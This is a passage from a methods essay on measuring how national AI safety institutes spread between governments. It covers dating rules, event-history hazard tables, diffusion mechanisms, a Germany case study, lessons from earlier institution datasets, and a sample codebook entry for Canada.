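| Announcement | Bletchley, 29 | 5 in 93 (5.4%) | 6 in 665 (0.9%) | 6 | 1.8 |
| Announcement | All, 194 | 5 in 93 (5.4%) | 7 in 6,766 (0.1%) | 52 | 4.0 |
| Start of work | Bletchley, 29 | 5 in 101 (5.0%) | 4 in 706 (0.6%) | 9 | 2.2 |
| Start of work | All, 194 | 5 in 101 (5.0%) | 4 in 6,646 (0.06%) | 82 | 4.5 |

Widening the risk set adds thousands of months in which governments with little AI industry did not found an institute. This makes the apparent effect of exposure about nine times as large without adding any information about the G7. Mallinson and Jansa discuss a partial remedy, the *cure model*, which also estimates the probability that a government will never adopt. But this requires estimating more parameters from the same few adoptions.

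The narrower set is more plausible, though not neutral. Britain invited the participants to Bletchley, so the list may favour governments it hoped to influence. Britain had also announced its own institute before the Declaration existed. The set leaves out Malaysia, which has announced an institute.

Network membership produces no usable row for this table. Counting would start in December 2024, when there are no adoptions left to count. If the researcher includes November, all ten adoptions fall among the unexposed, while Germany and Italy are exposed in the following months but don't join. The estimate of r then goes to minus infinity, which would imply that earlier adoptions made later ones impossible. Statisticians call this problem *separation*, and Mallinson and Jansa encountered it when they fitted models to the first few adoptions of a policy.

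Once Britain had adopted, the other six G7 members counted as exposed and no other country did. The large ratios in the table therefore also compare the G7 with everyone else, and large, rich economies may found institutes sooner for other reasons. This means the ratios are not evidence that G7 members influenced each other. Counting how many other members had adopted gives a better test, because that number changes over time within the group.

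| Other G7 members that had adopted | Hazard by announcement | Hazard by start of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 6 (17%) | 2 in 18 (11%) |
| 2 | 1 in 5 (20%) | – |
| 3 | 1 in 16 (6%) | 1 in 36 (3%) |
| 4 | 1 in 27 (4%) | 1 in 6 (17%) |
| 5 | 1 in 34 (3%) | 1 in 38 (3%) |
| 6 | 0 in 5 | 0 in 3 |

When adoption is dated by announcement, the hazard mostly falls as exposure grows, whereas diffusion should make it rise. When adoption is dated by the start of work, there is no clear trend, and the 17 per cent comes from France alone. Neither column rules out influence, because the keenest governments adopt first and those left in the risk set are more reluctant. But a researcher would report strong diffusion after comparing the G7 with outsiders, and none after looking only within the G7.

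### The explanation each rule favours

A model of policy change from Braun and Gilardi (2006), in *Taking 'Galton's Problem' Seriously*, helps explain why different dates point to different causes. In their model, a government replaces an old policy with a new one if

n·U_new − m·U_old > C/p.

Here n and m are the effectiveness of the new and old policies. The two U terms are their payoffs, which combine votes with the government's own preferences. C is the cost of making the change, and p is the probability that the attempt succeeds. Learning from others changes a government's estimate of effectiveness. Symbolic imitation, a form of emulation, changes the payoffs because governments gain from adopting what others consider proper.

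A hypothetical example shows how the choice of event matters. Suppose a government acts only if the expected gain from the new policy exceeds the cost of acting divided by the chance of success. If both policies have an effectiveness of 0.5, and the payoffs are 1.4 for the new policy and 1 for the old, the expected gain is 0.2. If announcing an institute costs 0.05 and has a 90 per cent chance of success, the gain must exceed about 0.06, so the government announces one. If staffing the institute costs 0.3 and has a 60 per cent chance of success, the gain must exceed 0.5, so the government does not begin staffing it.

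Announcing an institute takes little effort, so a modest gain in reputation can be enough reason to do it. Announcement dates therefore tend to favour emulation and summit pressure as explanations. Seven of the thirteen announcements came within two weeks of the Bletchley, Seoul or Paris summit, although those weeks make up only about 8 per cent of the time between the first announcement and the last. Only three of the ten dates on which work started fall in the same periods. The clustering is good evidence that summits affected when governments made their announcements, but weaker evidence that summits affected what they decided, because a ministry with a finished plan also has good reason to save the news for a summit.

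The date an institute starts work partly reflects state capacity, because it includes the time a government needs to find money, staff and premises. A researcher who fits a model to these dates may conclude that capable administrations adopt sooner, when the difference is that they carry out decisions faster.

Suppose a researcher dates adoption by when a country joined the network and also gives extra weight to fellow members, on the theory that they learn from each other. Members will then appear to follow other members because the same list defines both adoption and exposure. Even without the extra weight, the model would be explaining invitations to the network, which closeness to the United States is likely to explain well.

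Using functional dates instead of announcement dates favours domestic need as an explanation of spread, because it moves some countries ahead of governments they appeared to follow. France drops from seven predecessors to five, and China from nine to at most six. These countries then have less exposure to earlier adopters, so the model will attribute more of their adoption to domestic traits, such as an existing measurement laboratory or a large AI industry. However, the exposure term counts only other governments' testing bodies, and it may miss other foreign influence, such as methods a laboratory took from a company or university abroad.

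### Germany in 2024 and 2026

If a coder dates Germany's adoption from its endorsement of the Seoul Statement in May 2024, Germany has five predecessors and adopts in the same month as South Korea and Singapore, so the summit becomes the natural explanation. In the G7 table, the announcement hazard with four earlier adopters rises from 4 to 33 per cent, because Germany becomes one adopter among three members at risk in a single month.

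If Germany is coded as adopting in June 2026, when it decided to found an institute, it has eleven predecessors and several more possible motives. Pralle and colleagues describe the decision as carrying out the Seoul commitment and name the British institute as an inspiration. They also report that the National Security Council's decision seems mainly to concern the cybersecurity challenges of advanced models. According to Wählisch, the issue gained wider attention in Germany during a public debate about the possible use of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, in cyberattacks on the country's financial system. There was also a domestic campaign, and in October 2025 a group of researchers proposed an institute with a broader remit.

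The commitment made at Seoul did not change between 2024 and 2026, so it can't explain by itself why Germany acted when it did. Alarm about a new model can't fully explain it either, because Italy endorsed the same Statement, is also in the G7 and could follow the same news, but has announced no institute. Concern about security doesn't require a new institute, since Germany could have given more money to its existing cybersecurity agency.

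Most plausibly, the security debate affected the timing, while Seoul and the British example supplied the form. A case study could test this. If the debate about Claude Mythos began only after 8 June, it did not cause the decision. If officials had a finished plan before the debate, the debate may have brought forward a decision that was already coming. The study would also need to establish whether someone carried the commitment from one government to the next or the new government found its own reasons. Olaf Scholz was chancellor when Germany endorsed the Seoul Statement, but Friedrich Merz led the council that took the decision.

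A researcher should also read the June decision separately from the August announcement. By August, the government planned for the institute to assess AI's opportunities as well as its risks, and to share findings with business and civil society. Someone who relied on the August text would probably underestimate how much cybersecurity mattered in June.

### Spread without influence

Germany's case is an example of what comparative researchers call *Galton's problem*, after the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. Countries that influence each other are not independent cases. In a study of whether rich countries tend to found AI safety institutes, ten institutes all modeled on the British one would provide much less evidence than ten that governments invented separately.

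The opposite mistake, which Braun and Gilardi call *spurious diffusion*, is to see influence where governments acted separately. They cite research that attributes the spread of an American style of law to economic liberalisation and political fragmentation within each country rather than to copying.

The time term can account for a shock that affects every government equally. But ChatGPT in 2022 and Claude Mythos in 2026 probably worried some governments more than others, such as those with large financial sectors or AI companies of their own. Many of these governments belong to the G7, so in a model with G7 weights, the effect of a shared worry could look like governments influencing each other.

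Braun and Gilardi point out that the argument for spurious diffusion tacitly assumes the problem has an obvious solution, since many governments are otherwise unlikely to reach the same one separately. The need to understand powerful AI models might well lead several governments to set up a testing team, but it is less likely to lead them all to the title "AI safety institute" and much the same list of tasks. The qualifying rule therefore affects the answer before the researcher enters any dates, because counting bodies by name selects cases in which copying is likely, while counting them by function adds cases in which it is unlikely.

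Governments can also learn separately from their own experience. In *Simulating policy diffusion through learning*, Adam (2016) reports an argument by Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008) that states solving problems independently can produce the adoption patterns researchers take for diffusion. Adam tested this with 49 simulated states on a seven-by-seven grid. Each state chose ten times between two policies, one more effective than the other. In one version the states learned only from their own results, and in the other they learned mainly from their neighbours' results. The simulation supported the argument, showing that researchers who rely on clusters of adopters risk finding diffusion where there is none.

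Adam suggests looking for reversals instead. In the simulation, states that learned from their neighbours were the ones that switched back and forth while their politics stayed stable. AI safety institutes offer few cases for this test so far. No government has clearly abandoned its institute, and the largest change of mission, in the United States, followed a change of president.

### How recent studies of AI policy code adoption

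Studies published in 2026 have examined the spread of AI policies that are easier to define than an AI safety institute. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched 205 states for national AI strategies and recorded whether each was published, in progress or only called for. By the end of 2025, they had found 95 published strategies, 30 in progress and 5 called for. Counting strategies in progress as adoptions would raise the total by almost a third, much as counting announcements raises the total for institutes.

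Faveri and Bhasin then compared the contents of 74 published strategies. Of these, 71 included support for AI research and 68 included ethical AI, but the strategies still differed on human rights and public participation. They warn that governments responding independently at the same time can produce similar policies. Shared broad goals are also weak evidence of copying, since almost any government with an AI strategy would support research.

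In *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, Das and Guha (2026) studied a more concrete design, the AI register, which is a public list of the AI systems a government uses. They recorded the year each register began and which of 23 types of information it asked for. If governments copy each other's recent designs, registers created around the same time should be more alike. On a scale where 1 means identical, pairs created within two years of each other had an average similarity of 0.540, compared with 0.504 for pairs created further apart. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 18 per cent of the time, so they found no good evidence that closeness in time made registers more alike.

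The result does not rule out copying, because a government can take an idea from abroad and adapt the form to its own administration. Das and Guha treat similarity as a possible sign of diffusion, not as a test of any mechanism. Likewise, France could have taken the idea of an AI safety institute from Britain, even though the two countries' institutes look quite different.

Researchers can check for spread more directly in American state legislation, because they can compare the wording of bills. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a 2026 conference paper on more than 600 bills from 2017 to 2025, found that copying between states was rare and mostly limited to definitions. Another study of state bills, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, calls the limited reuse of text across states a sign of "cautious or selective diffusion". Much of the similarity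 came from legislators reintroducing bills in their own state, which a careless researcher could count as spread.

These studies show the value of recording what governments adopted as well as when. None of them is an event history of national AI institutions, so they provide no estimate of r to compare with the figures above.

### Evidence that could separate the mechanisms

Dates alone will rarely identify a mechanism. Gilardi (2010) observed that even in established diffusion research, the evidence is usually not enough to distinguish convincingly between learning, competition and emulation. Das and Guha list the kinds of evidence that would help: direct borrowing of templates, technical assistance, shared professional networks and records of how policymakers chose a design. A case study of AI safety institutes could look for the same evidence.

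| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Learning | Briefing papers discuss what another institute's tests achieved, or the new design fixes a known weakness |
| Emulation | The government copies the title and list of tasks without discussing whether the original works |
| Competition | Officials warn of losing AI companies or influence over technical standards |
| Coercion | A stronger government attached conditions or applied pressure before the decision |
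| Separate response | Plans predate the foreign institutes, or refer only to events at home |

Official announcements are a poor source for a government's motives. Governments like to present their decisions as leadership, or as fulfilling an international promise, and may leave out a less flattering motive. Internal papers from before the decision are better, although security ministries may withhold them for decades.

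Interviews could fill some of the gaps. Berry and Berry noted that interviews can distinguish real influence from adoptions that merely happened at similar times, provided officials answer accurately. They thought interviews impractical for policies that had spread over decades, because the officials responsible for early adoptions would have left or forgotten. AI safety institutes avoid much of that problem because the first was announced only three years ago. A researcher should ask officials which foreign institutes they studied before asking whether Britain influenced them, because the second is a leading question.

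Researchers can check what officials say by looking for copied design features. Shared language about "advanced AI" is little evidence of copying because the phrase is so common. An unusual division of tasks or a distinctive definition is better evidence, especially if an error or odd phrase was copied too. Researchers also have to rule out that both governments took the wording from a common source, such as the Seoul Statement.

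### What about a dozen cases can support

Even with perfect dates, the announcement model for the Bletchley governments would rest on only eleven adoptions after Britain's. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval around its r of 1.8 runs from about 0.6 to 3.0, so exposure could multiply the odds of adoption by anything from about 2 to about 21. Even that interval is too narrow, because it assumes that the rows are independent, and Galton's problem means they are not.

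Mallinson and Jansa measured how much such early estimates can change. They took 83 policies that at least 42 American states had eventually adopted and fitted the same model repeatedly, adding later adoptions each time. The estimated effect of neighbouring states often shifted substantially while the model contained fewer than about 20 adoptions, and its statistical significance was unreliable even after that. For laws protecting victims of sex crimes during criminal proceedings, the effect was insignificant at first, became significant, lost significance at 40 adopters and regained it by 48.

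This is partly because early and late adopters often act for different reasons. One study found that medical marijuana policy spread between states with similar ideologies, but the effect disappeared when the researchers added later adoptions. The first dozen governments to found an AI safety institute may likewise be a poor guide to the next dozen, because most of the first dozen had a large AI industry or a seat at the early summits.

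Early results can still be right. In Mallinson and Jansa's rerun of the lottery data, the effect of neighbours became significant in the second round, when the model had only a handful of adopters, and stayed significant as the total rose to 44. They set no minimum number of cases and argue that researchers should study AI policy throughout its spread, provided they present early findings as findings about early adopters.

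Two findings besides Britain's early lead pass that more modest test. The other G7 members adopted at a much higher rate than countries outside the G7 under both dating rules and both risk sets in the example. Announcements also clustered around summits much more than starts of work did. The data do not support the stronger claim that each new institute made the next one more likely, because the result changes with the weights and the dating rule.

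Tracing how an individual government reached its decision can explain more than the model can. The British example very probably influenced Germany's design, whatever prompted the decision. British influence on the EU's AI Office is harder to argue for, because the EU's plans came first. These claims about two cases are useful even if nobody can estimate a reliable average effect for all thirteen.

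## Writing a codebook from earlier practice

Social scientists were coding the spread of public institutions decades before Britain announced an AI safety institute. Their work on human rights institutions, regulatory agencies and environment ministries is the natural starting point for a codebook. A codebook is the set of written rules that tells coders what to enter in each column of a dataset.

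### Human rights institutions

National human rights institutions are state bodies that promote and protect human rights. In *National Incorporation of Global Human Rights*, Koo and Ramirez (2009) used event history analysis to study how these institutions spread between 1966 and 2004. They analysed human rights commissions separately from classical ombudsman offices, which investigate complaints against public administration.

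Coding commissions and ombudsman offices separately revealed a difference that a single column would have hidden. The founding of commissions depended partly on national circumstances that made a commission easier or more reasonable to set up, and partly on worldwide conditions, such as the number of human rights organisations and conferences. The founding of ombudsman offices depended only on the worldwide conditions.

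Researchers in this field can measure an institution's quality separately from its founding date, using grades from a global alliance in which the institutions review each other. The alliance grades them against the Paris Principles, the UN's standards for their independence and mandate. An A grade brings the right to speak in the UN Human Rights Council. In *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?* (2017), Linos and Pegram found that formal safeguards contribute greatly to an institution's effectiveness, even under authoritarian governments. In a letter accompanying Linos and Pegram's *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (2016), Linos described the safeguards the UN had promoted as "a very idiosyncratic set". Design features are therefore worth recording, because they affect performance and unusual ones can help to trace influence.

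The grades also need dates, because both the grades and the scale change. The alliance downgraded Sri Lanka's institution in 2007, Honduras's in 2010, Thailand's in 2014 and Venezuela's in 2015. It dropped the grade "A(reserved)" in 2010 and "C" in 2017. A good grade also does not prove independence. Alkarama, a human rights group, objected in 2016 that Qatar's committee would keep its A despite lacking independence from the executive.

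Even a well-documented founding can have two legal dates. Peru's constitution provided for a human rights ombudsman on 31 December 1993, but the law organising the office dates from 8 August 1995. In yearly data, Peru's adoption year is 1993 or 1995, depending on which text the coder uses.

### Regulatory agencies and environment ministries

*The global diffusion of regulatory agencies* (Jordana, Levi-Faur and Fernández i Marín, 2011) covers 48 countries and 15 sectors from 1966 to 2007. Adoption is counted by sector, so one country can adopt several times, and there are up to 720 country-sector pairs. The 2009 working paper of the same title covered 16 sectors from the 1920s onward, so the scope of the dataset changed before publication. Both versions are about the spread of *autonomous* regulatory agencies.

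The data on environment ministries began with *The international sources of policy convergence* (Busch and Jörgens, 2005), which studied 43 industrialised and Central and Eastern European countries and set minimum criteria for each policy or institution. Each had to apply nationwide, and a government or parliament had to adopt it by formal decision. Smaller differences, such as the number of civil servants, did not matter.

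Busch and Jörgens counted environment ministries and environmental agencies separately and left out environmental departments inside other ministries. By 2003, every country in their set except the United States had an environment ministry. But in the 1970s, the United States, Denmark, Sweden, Japan and Switzerland had founded agencies with powers comparable to a ministry's. A dataset of ministries alone would miss the United States and might date adoption too late for some of the other four.

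Busch and Jörgens also tried a different way of counting for feed-in tariffs, which guarantee a fixed price for renewable electricity. New introductions averaged 1.4 a year from 1988 to 1998 and 0.6 from 1999 to 2003, and the slowdown was sharper when they took account of governments that had abolished their tariffs.

In *The Global Spread of Environmental Ministries*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) extended the ministry data to most of the world for 1960 to 2009. They found that democratisation allows international factors to promote the founding of a ministry. Their variable, described in the Quality of Government Institute's *Environmental ministry establishment*, is 1 in the year a country establishes a national ministry and 0 in every other year. A zero can therefore mean that a country has no ministry yet or that it has had one for thirty years. This works for a model that drops each country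 after adoption, but anyone who reads the variable as a list of existing ministries will wrongly count countries with older ministries as having none.

| Study | Coverage | What counts as adoption | What the data keep separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koo and Ramirez | 1966–2004 | Founding of a human rights institution | Commissions and ombudsman offices |
| Jordana and colleagues | 48 countries, 15 sectors, 1966–2007 | Establishment of an autonomous regulatory agency | Sectors |
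| Busch and Jörgens | 43 countries, 1945–2000, with some counts to 2003 | Formal national decision | Ministries and agencies |
| Aklin and Urpelainen | Most of the world, 1960–2009 | Year a national ministry is established | Nothing, since only ministries count |

### What carries over to thirteen governments

The most useful practices to borrow are writing minimum criteria, separating institutional forms, and checking whether later abolitions change the results. The specific criteria of Busch and Jörgens need more care. Applied to the thirteen governments that have announced an AI safety institute or a close equivalent, they would exclude China, because no formal government decision is known. They would also exclude the EU if "nationwide" means that only states count.

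Organisational separateness is a poor criterion to carry over from earlier studies to AI safety institutes. Busch and Jörgens excluded departments inside other ministries, Jordana and colleagues studied autonomous agencies, and Linos described human rights institutions as independent agencies. But Britain launched its AI safety institute inside a ministry, and the American one is inside a standards agency. A codebook that required autonomy would therefore exclude Britain and the United States, the two countries that the others are thought to have followed.

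Yearly dates are also too coarse for these thirteen announcements, although a few ties per year do little damage in a dataset that covers fifty years. Of the 78 possible pairs of governments, 16 (about a fifth) have the same date when dates are recorded by year, and only two when they are recorded by month.

Koo and Ramirez split their cases by form, but there are too few new units, designated bodies and joint arrangements here to fit a separate model to each. The dataset should still include the form, because a reader can look for a pattern in thirteen rows without fitting a model.

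Busch and Jörgens thought it implausible that governments had founded environment ministries independently, partly because environmental problems had been on national agendas for decades and had not suddenly worsened when ministries multiplied in the early 1970s and 1990s. That reasoning doesn't carry over to AI safety institutes, because advanced AI did change suddenly. A burst of new institutes is therefore much weaker evidence that governments were watching each other.

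It is also too early to judge the institutes by their effects. Human rights institutions reduce abuses such as torture, but only about five years after their founding, according to research described by the Stanford Graduate School of Education. Before that, recorded abuses seem to rise because more people report them. No AI safety institute is five years old yet, and a new testing body could also make AI look more dangerous at first by finding more problems.

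### Recording events before coding adoption

The coder should begin with a log of events and leave the question of adoption until later. A promise, a budget, a director's appointment and a first test each get their own row, with these fields:

- the government, the body and the type of event
- the earliest and latest possible date
- the source, its type and its publication date
- the sentence that supports the entry, in the original language
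- a saved copy of the source
- the coder's initials and any doubt about the entry

A separate program then applies the dating rule to the log, using the same rule for every country. If a reviewer prefers launch dates to announcement dates, the researcher can change a line of the program without changing the evidence.

Form, function and membership should be separate variables. *Form* covers the official title, the host, the legal basis and the institutional type, such as a new unit or a designated body. *Function* can use the earlier checklist of state control, staff, evaluation and output, scored for each year with the evidence beside each score. *Membership* records how, if at all, a government is represented in the international network. Yearly status and any exit go in separate columns. "Unknown" and "no" need different codes throughout.

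### Ranking the sources

When sources disagree about a date, a fixed order of preference keeps coders from choosing the one they like. A sensible default is:

1. The legal text or other founding instrument
2. A government notice from the time of the event
3. The body's own website
4. Press reports and think-tank tables

The order ranks sources by authority, but a more authoritative source is not always better evidence. A statute is the best evidence of when a body acquired its powers, but almost no evidence of whether anyone was working there. For dating the start of work, a dated test report or a notice appointing staff should outrank the law. The body's own site comes third because organisations rewrite their histories, as NIST did when it credited CAISI with founding the network.

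A lower-ranked source can fill a gap or narrow a date range. It should override a higher-ranked one only if it describes the event specifically and a second source confirms it without relying on the first. Coders should also log the rejected date and the reason for rejecting it, since a later coder may find that the official notice was wrong.

### Entering uncertain dates

Every event gets two dates, the earliest and latest it could have happened, which are identical when the day is known. "May 2024" becomes 1 May to 31 May. The codebook also has to define vague phrases before coding begins, for example "early August" as 1 to 10 August and "early 2026" as January to April. These definitions are arbitrary, but two coders who use them will at least enter the same range.

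Ranges also show when the evidence supports a claim that one government acted before another. The first government's latest possible date must be earlier than the second's earliest. Suppose the American institute started work sometime between the director's appointment in February 2024 and the arrival of the head of AI safety in April, and the other start dates are as in the adoption table. Ten governments have an institute that has started work, and the order is then unknown in two of the 45 pairs they form. The American range overlaps Japan's launch, and Australia's range overlaps Germany's.

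### Measuring agreement between coders

Two people should code every case independently from the same codebook, and at least one of them should read the language of the government concerned. The list of cases should include bodies that might not qualify, such as Kenya's AI centre of excellence, as well as the familiar institutes. If every body on the list obviously qualifies, the coders can easily agree on all of them, and their agreement is only weak evidence that the codebook is reliable.

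Suppose that they judge 20 candidate bodies and decide as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Coder B: qualifies | Coder B: does not |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: qualifies | 9 | 3 |
| Coder A: does not | 1 | 7 |

They agree on 16 of the 20, or 80 per cent, but two people tossing coins would also agree fairly often. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder says yes. Coder A accepts 60 per cent of the bodies and coder B 50 per cent. By chance, both would say yes in 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of cases and both no in 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so p_e is 0.50. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.60. With only 20 bodies, the usual approximate 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.95, so this kappa is too imprecise to be much more than a rough warning about the codebook.

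Kappa in this basic form treats a disagreement of one day as no better than one of two years. For dates, *Krippendorff's alpha* is more suitable because it can take distance into account:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average squared difference between the two coders' dates for the same government. D_e is the average squared difference between all pairs of dates in the set, regardless of government or coder. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 when the coders do no better than chance. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised it, advised relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.80.

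The Singapore case shows why the coders should never report alpha alone. Suppose they agree on the announcement dates of twelve governments, but one coder dates Singapore's to 22 May 2024 and the other to 1 June 2022. The difference is 721 days, so D_o is 721²/13, or about 40,000. D_e is about 294,000 if China is dated to the middle of February 2025. Alpha is then 0.86, which is above Krippendorff's threshold even though the coders disagree about which government adopted first.

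The published agreement rate should be the one calculated before the coders discuss their differences. They can then settle each difference, with a third person deciding if they can't, and keep both original codes in the file. If most disagreements concern one rule, that rule needs rewriting, and both coders should apply the new version to every case, including those they had agreed on.

### Choosing the main rule

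The research question should determine the main rule, and the researcher should write the choice down, with a public timestamp, before running any model.

| Question | Main rule | What can go wrong with another rule |
|---|---|---|
| When did the idea reach governments' agendas? | Announcement | Launch dates turn South Korea's promise in May 2024 into a November decision |
| When did states gain the capacity to test AI? | Start of work | Announcements credit Malaysia with an institute still in development |
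| Who gained admission to the diplomatic group? | Network membership | A list of national institutes leaves out Kenya |
| Is anyone in the state doing the work? | Function | Official titles miss the EU's AI Office and China's testing bodies |

A study of how firmly governments committed themselves could use the legal act instead, but with only three cases it would have to compare documents rather than fit a statistical model.

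The written plan has to be specific enough to rule out some coding choices. "We will study adoption by announcement" leaves nearly everything open. A better version would define adoption as the first official commitment to a particular body, dated by month. It would cover the 29 governments at Bletchley, with the EU as a separate case, and would not count a change of name as an exit. It would specify the weights for exposure and how to code a date range that spans two months. It would also define in advance what counts as a different result under another coding rule, such as a change in the sign of the main effect.

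The researcher then publishes the same analysis under the other rules in a table, with one row for each rule showing the estimate and the number of adoptions and ties. The table should also include rows where the analysis fails, because readers can learn something about a rule when a model of network membership cannot produce an estimate under it.

### A sample entry for Canada

Canada is a useful test because its dates are clear and its entry still has gaps. The event log would begin like this:

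| Event | Earliest date | Latest date | Source type | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime minister promises an institute, with C$50 million | 7 April 2024 | 7 April 2024 | Government notice | Announcement |
| Federal budget includes the money | 16 April 2024 | 16 April 2024 | Budget document | Funding |
| Canada endorses the Seoul Statement | 21 May 2024 | 21 May 2024 | Endorsed text | General support only |
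| Government launches the institute | 12 November 2024 | 12 November 2024 | Government notice | Start of work |
| The network first meets, with Canada as a member | 21 November 2024 | 21 November 2024 | Network's joint statement | Membership |
| Institute publishes a paper on evaluation | 1 January 2026 | 5 December 2026 | The body's own publication | Function |

From these events and the institute's public description, the coder fills in the variables:

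| Variable | Code | Reason or doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Official title | AI safety institute | Abbreviated CAISI, so check that no American source has slipped in |
| Form | New unit that works through existing organisations | Some coders may prefer "joint arrangement" |
| Legal act | None known | An executive decision with money in the budget |
| Announcement | 7 April 2024 | High confidence |
| Start of work | 12 November 2024 | Medium confidence, because a launch does not prove that staff were in place |
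| Function | From 12 November 2024 at the earliest | The first dated evidence is the 2026 paper |
| Checklist in 2026 | State control 2, staff 1, evaluation at least 1, output at least 1 | A joint test with Singapore's institute may justify a 2 for evaluation |
| Membership | Own seat from 21 November 2024 | High confidence |
| Status at the end of 2026 | Working | Provisional until the year is over |

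The 2026 paper has a wide date range because only its year is established here. A coder who has the publication date would replace the range with that day. Dating the joint test with Singapore could move the first evidence of function even earlier. The adoption curve used the early end of the range for Canada's function, so a researcher who needs proof of testing should use the later end and check whether anything changes.

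Canada's institute started work and Canada joined the network nine days apart in November 2024. Monthly data place both events in the same month, so only the log records their order.

### Too many ways to code a case

Having this many variables creates a risk of selective reporting. With five dating rules, four kinds of qualifying rule, three treatments of the EU and two ways of handling exits, a researcher has 120 versions of the dataset and can publish whichever one supports a favoured theory. If a researcher ran just 20 unrelated tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 64 per cent. The 120 versions share most of their data, so they are not unrelated tests, but some would probably still give a striking result by luck.

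However, a researcher who publishes a single column of dates has the same freedom, and readers can't see how they used it. Separate variables let a critic rebuild the other versions in an afternoon. The plan written beforehand limits which version the researcher can base the main conclusion on.

Counting how many of the 120 versions agree is a poor substitute for that plan. Some versions combine rules that make no sense together, such as requiring the official title while dating adoption from work done years before anyone used it. Others differ so little that they amount to the same test. If a theory doesn't hold under the one rule that fits its question, it has failed, even if it holds under 100 weak versions.

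A prior plan offers less protection here than in a laboratory experiment, because anyone writing one in December 2026 already knows the main dates and can guess which rule will favour which explanation. Future cases are a better test. A researcher could fix the codebook now, predict which governments will act next and why, and apply the rules unchanged when Malaysia's institute opens, or if Kenya approves its draft policy or Italy announces an institute.
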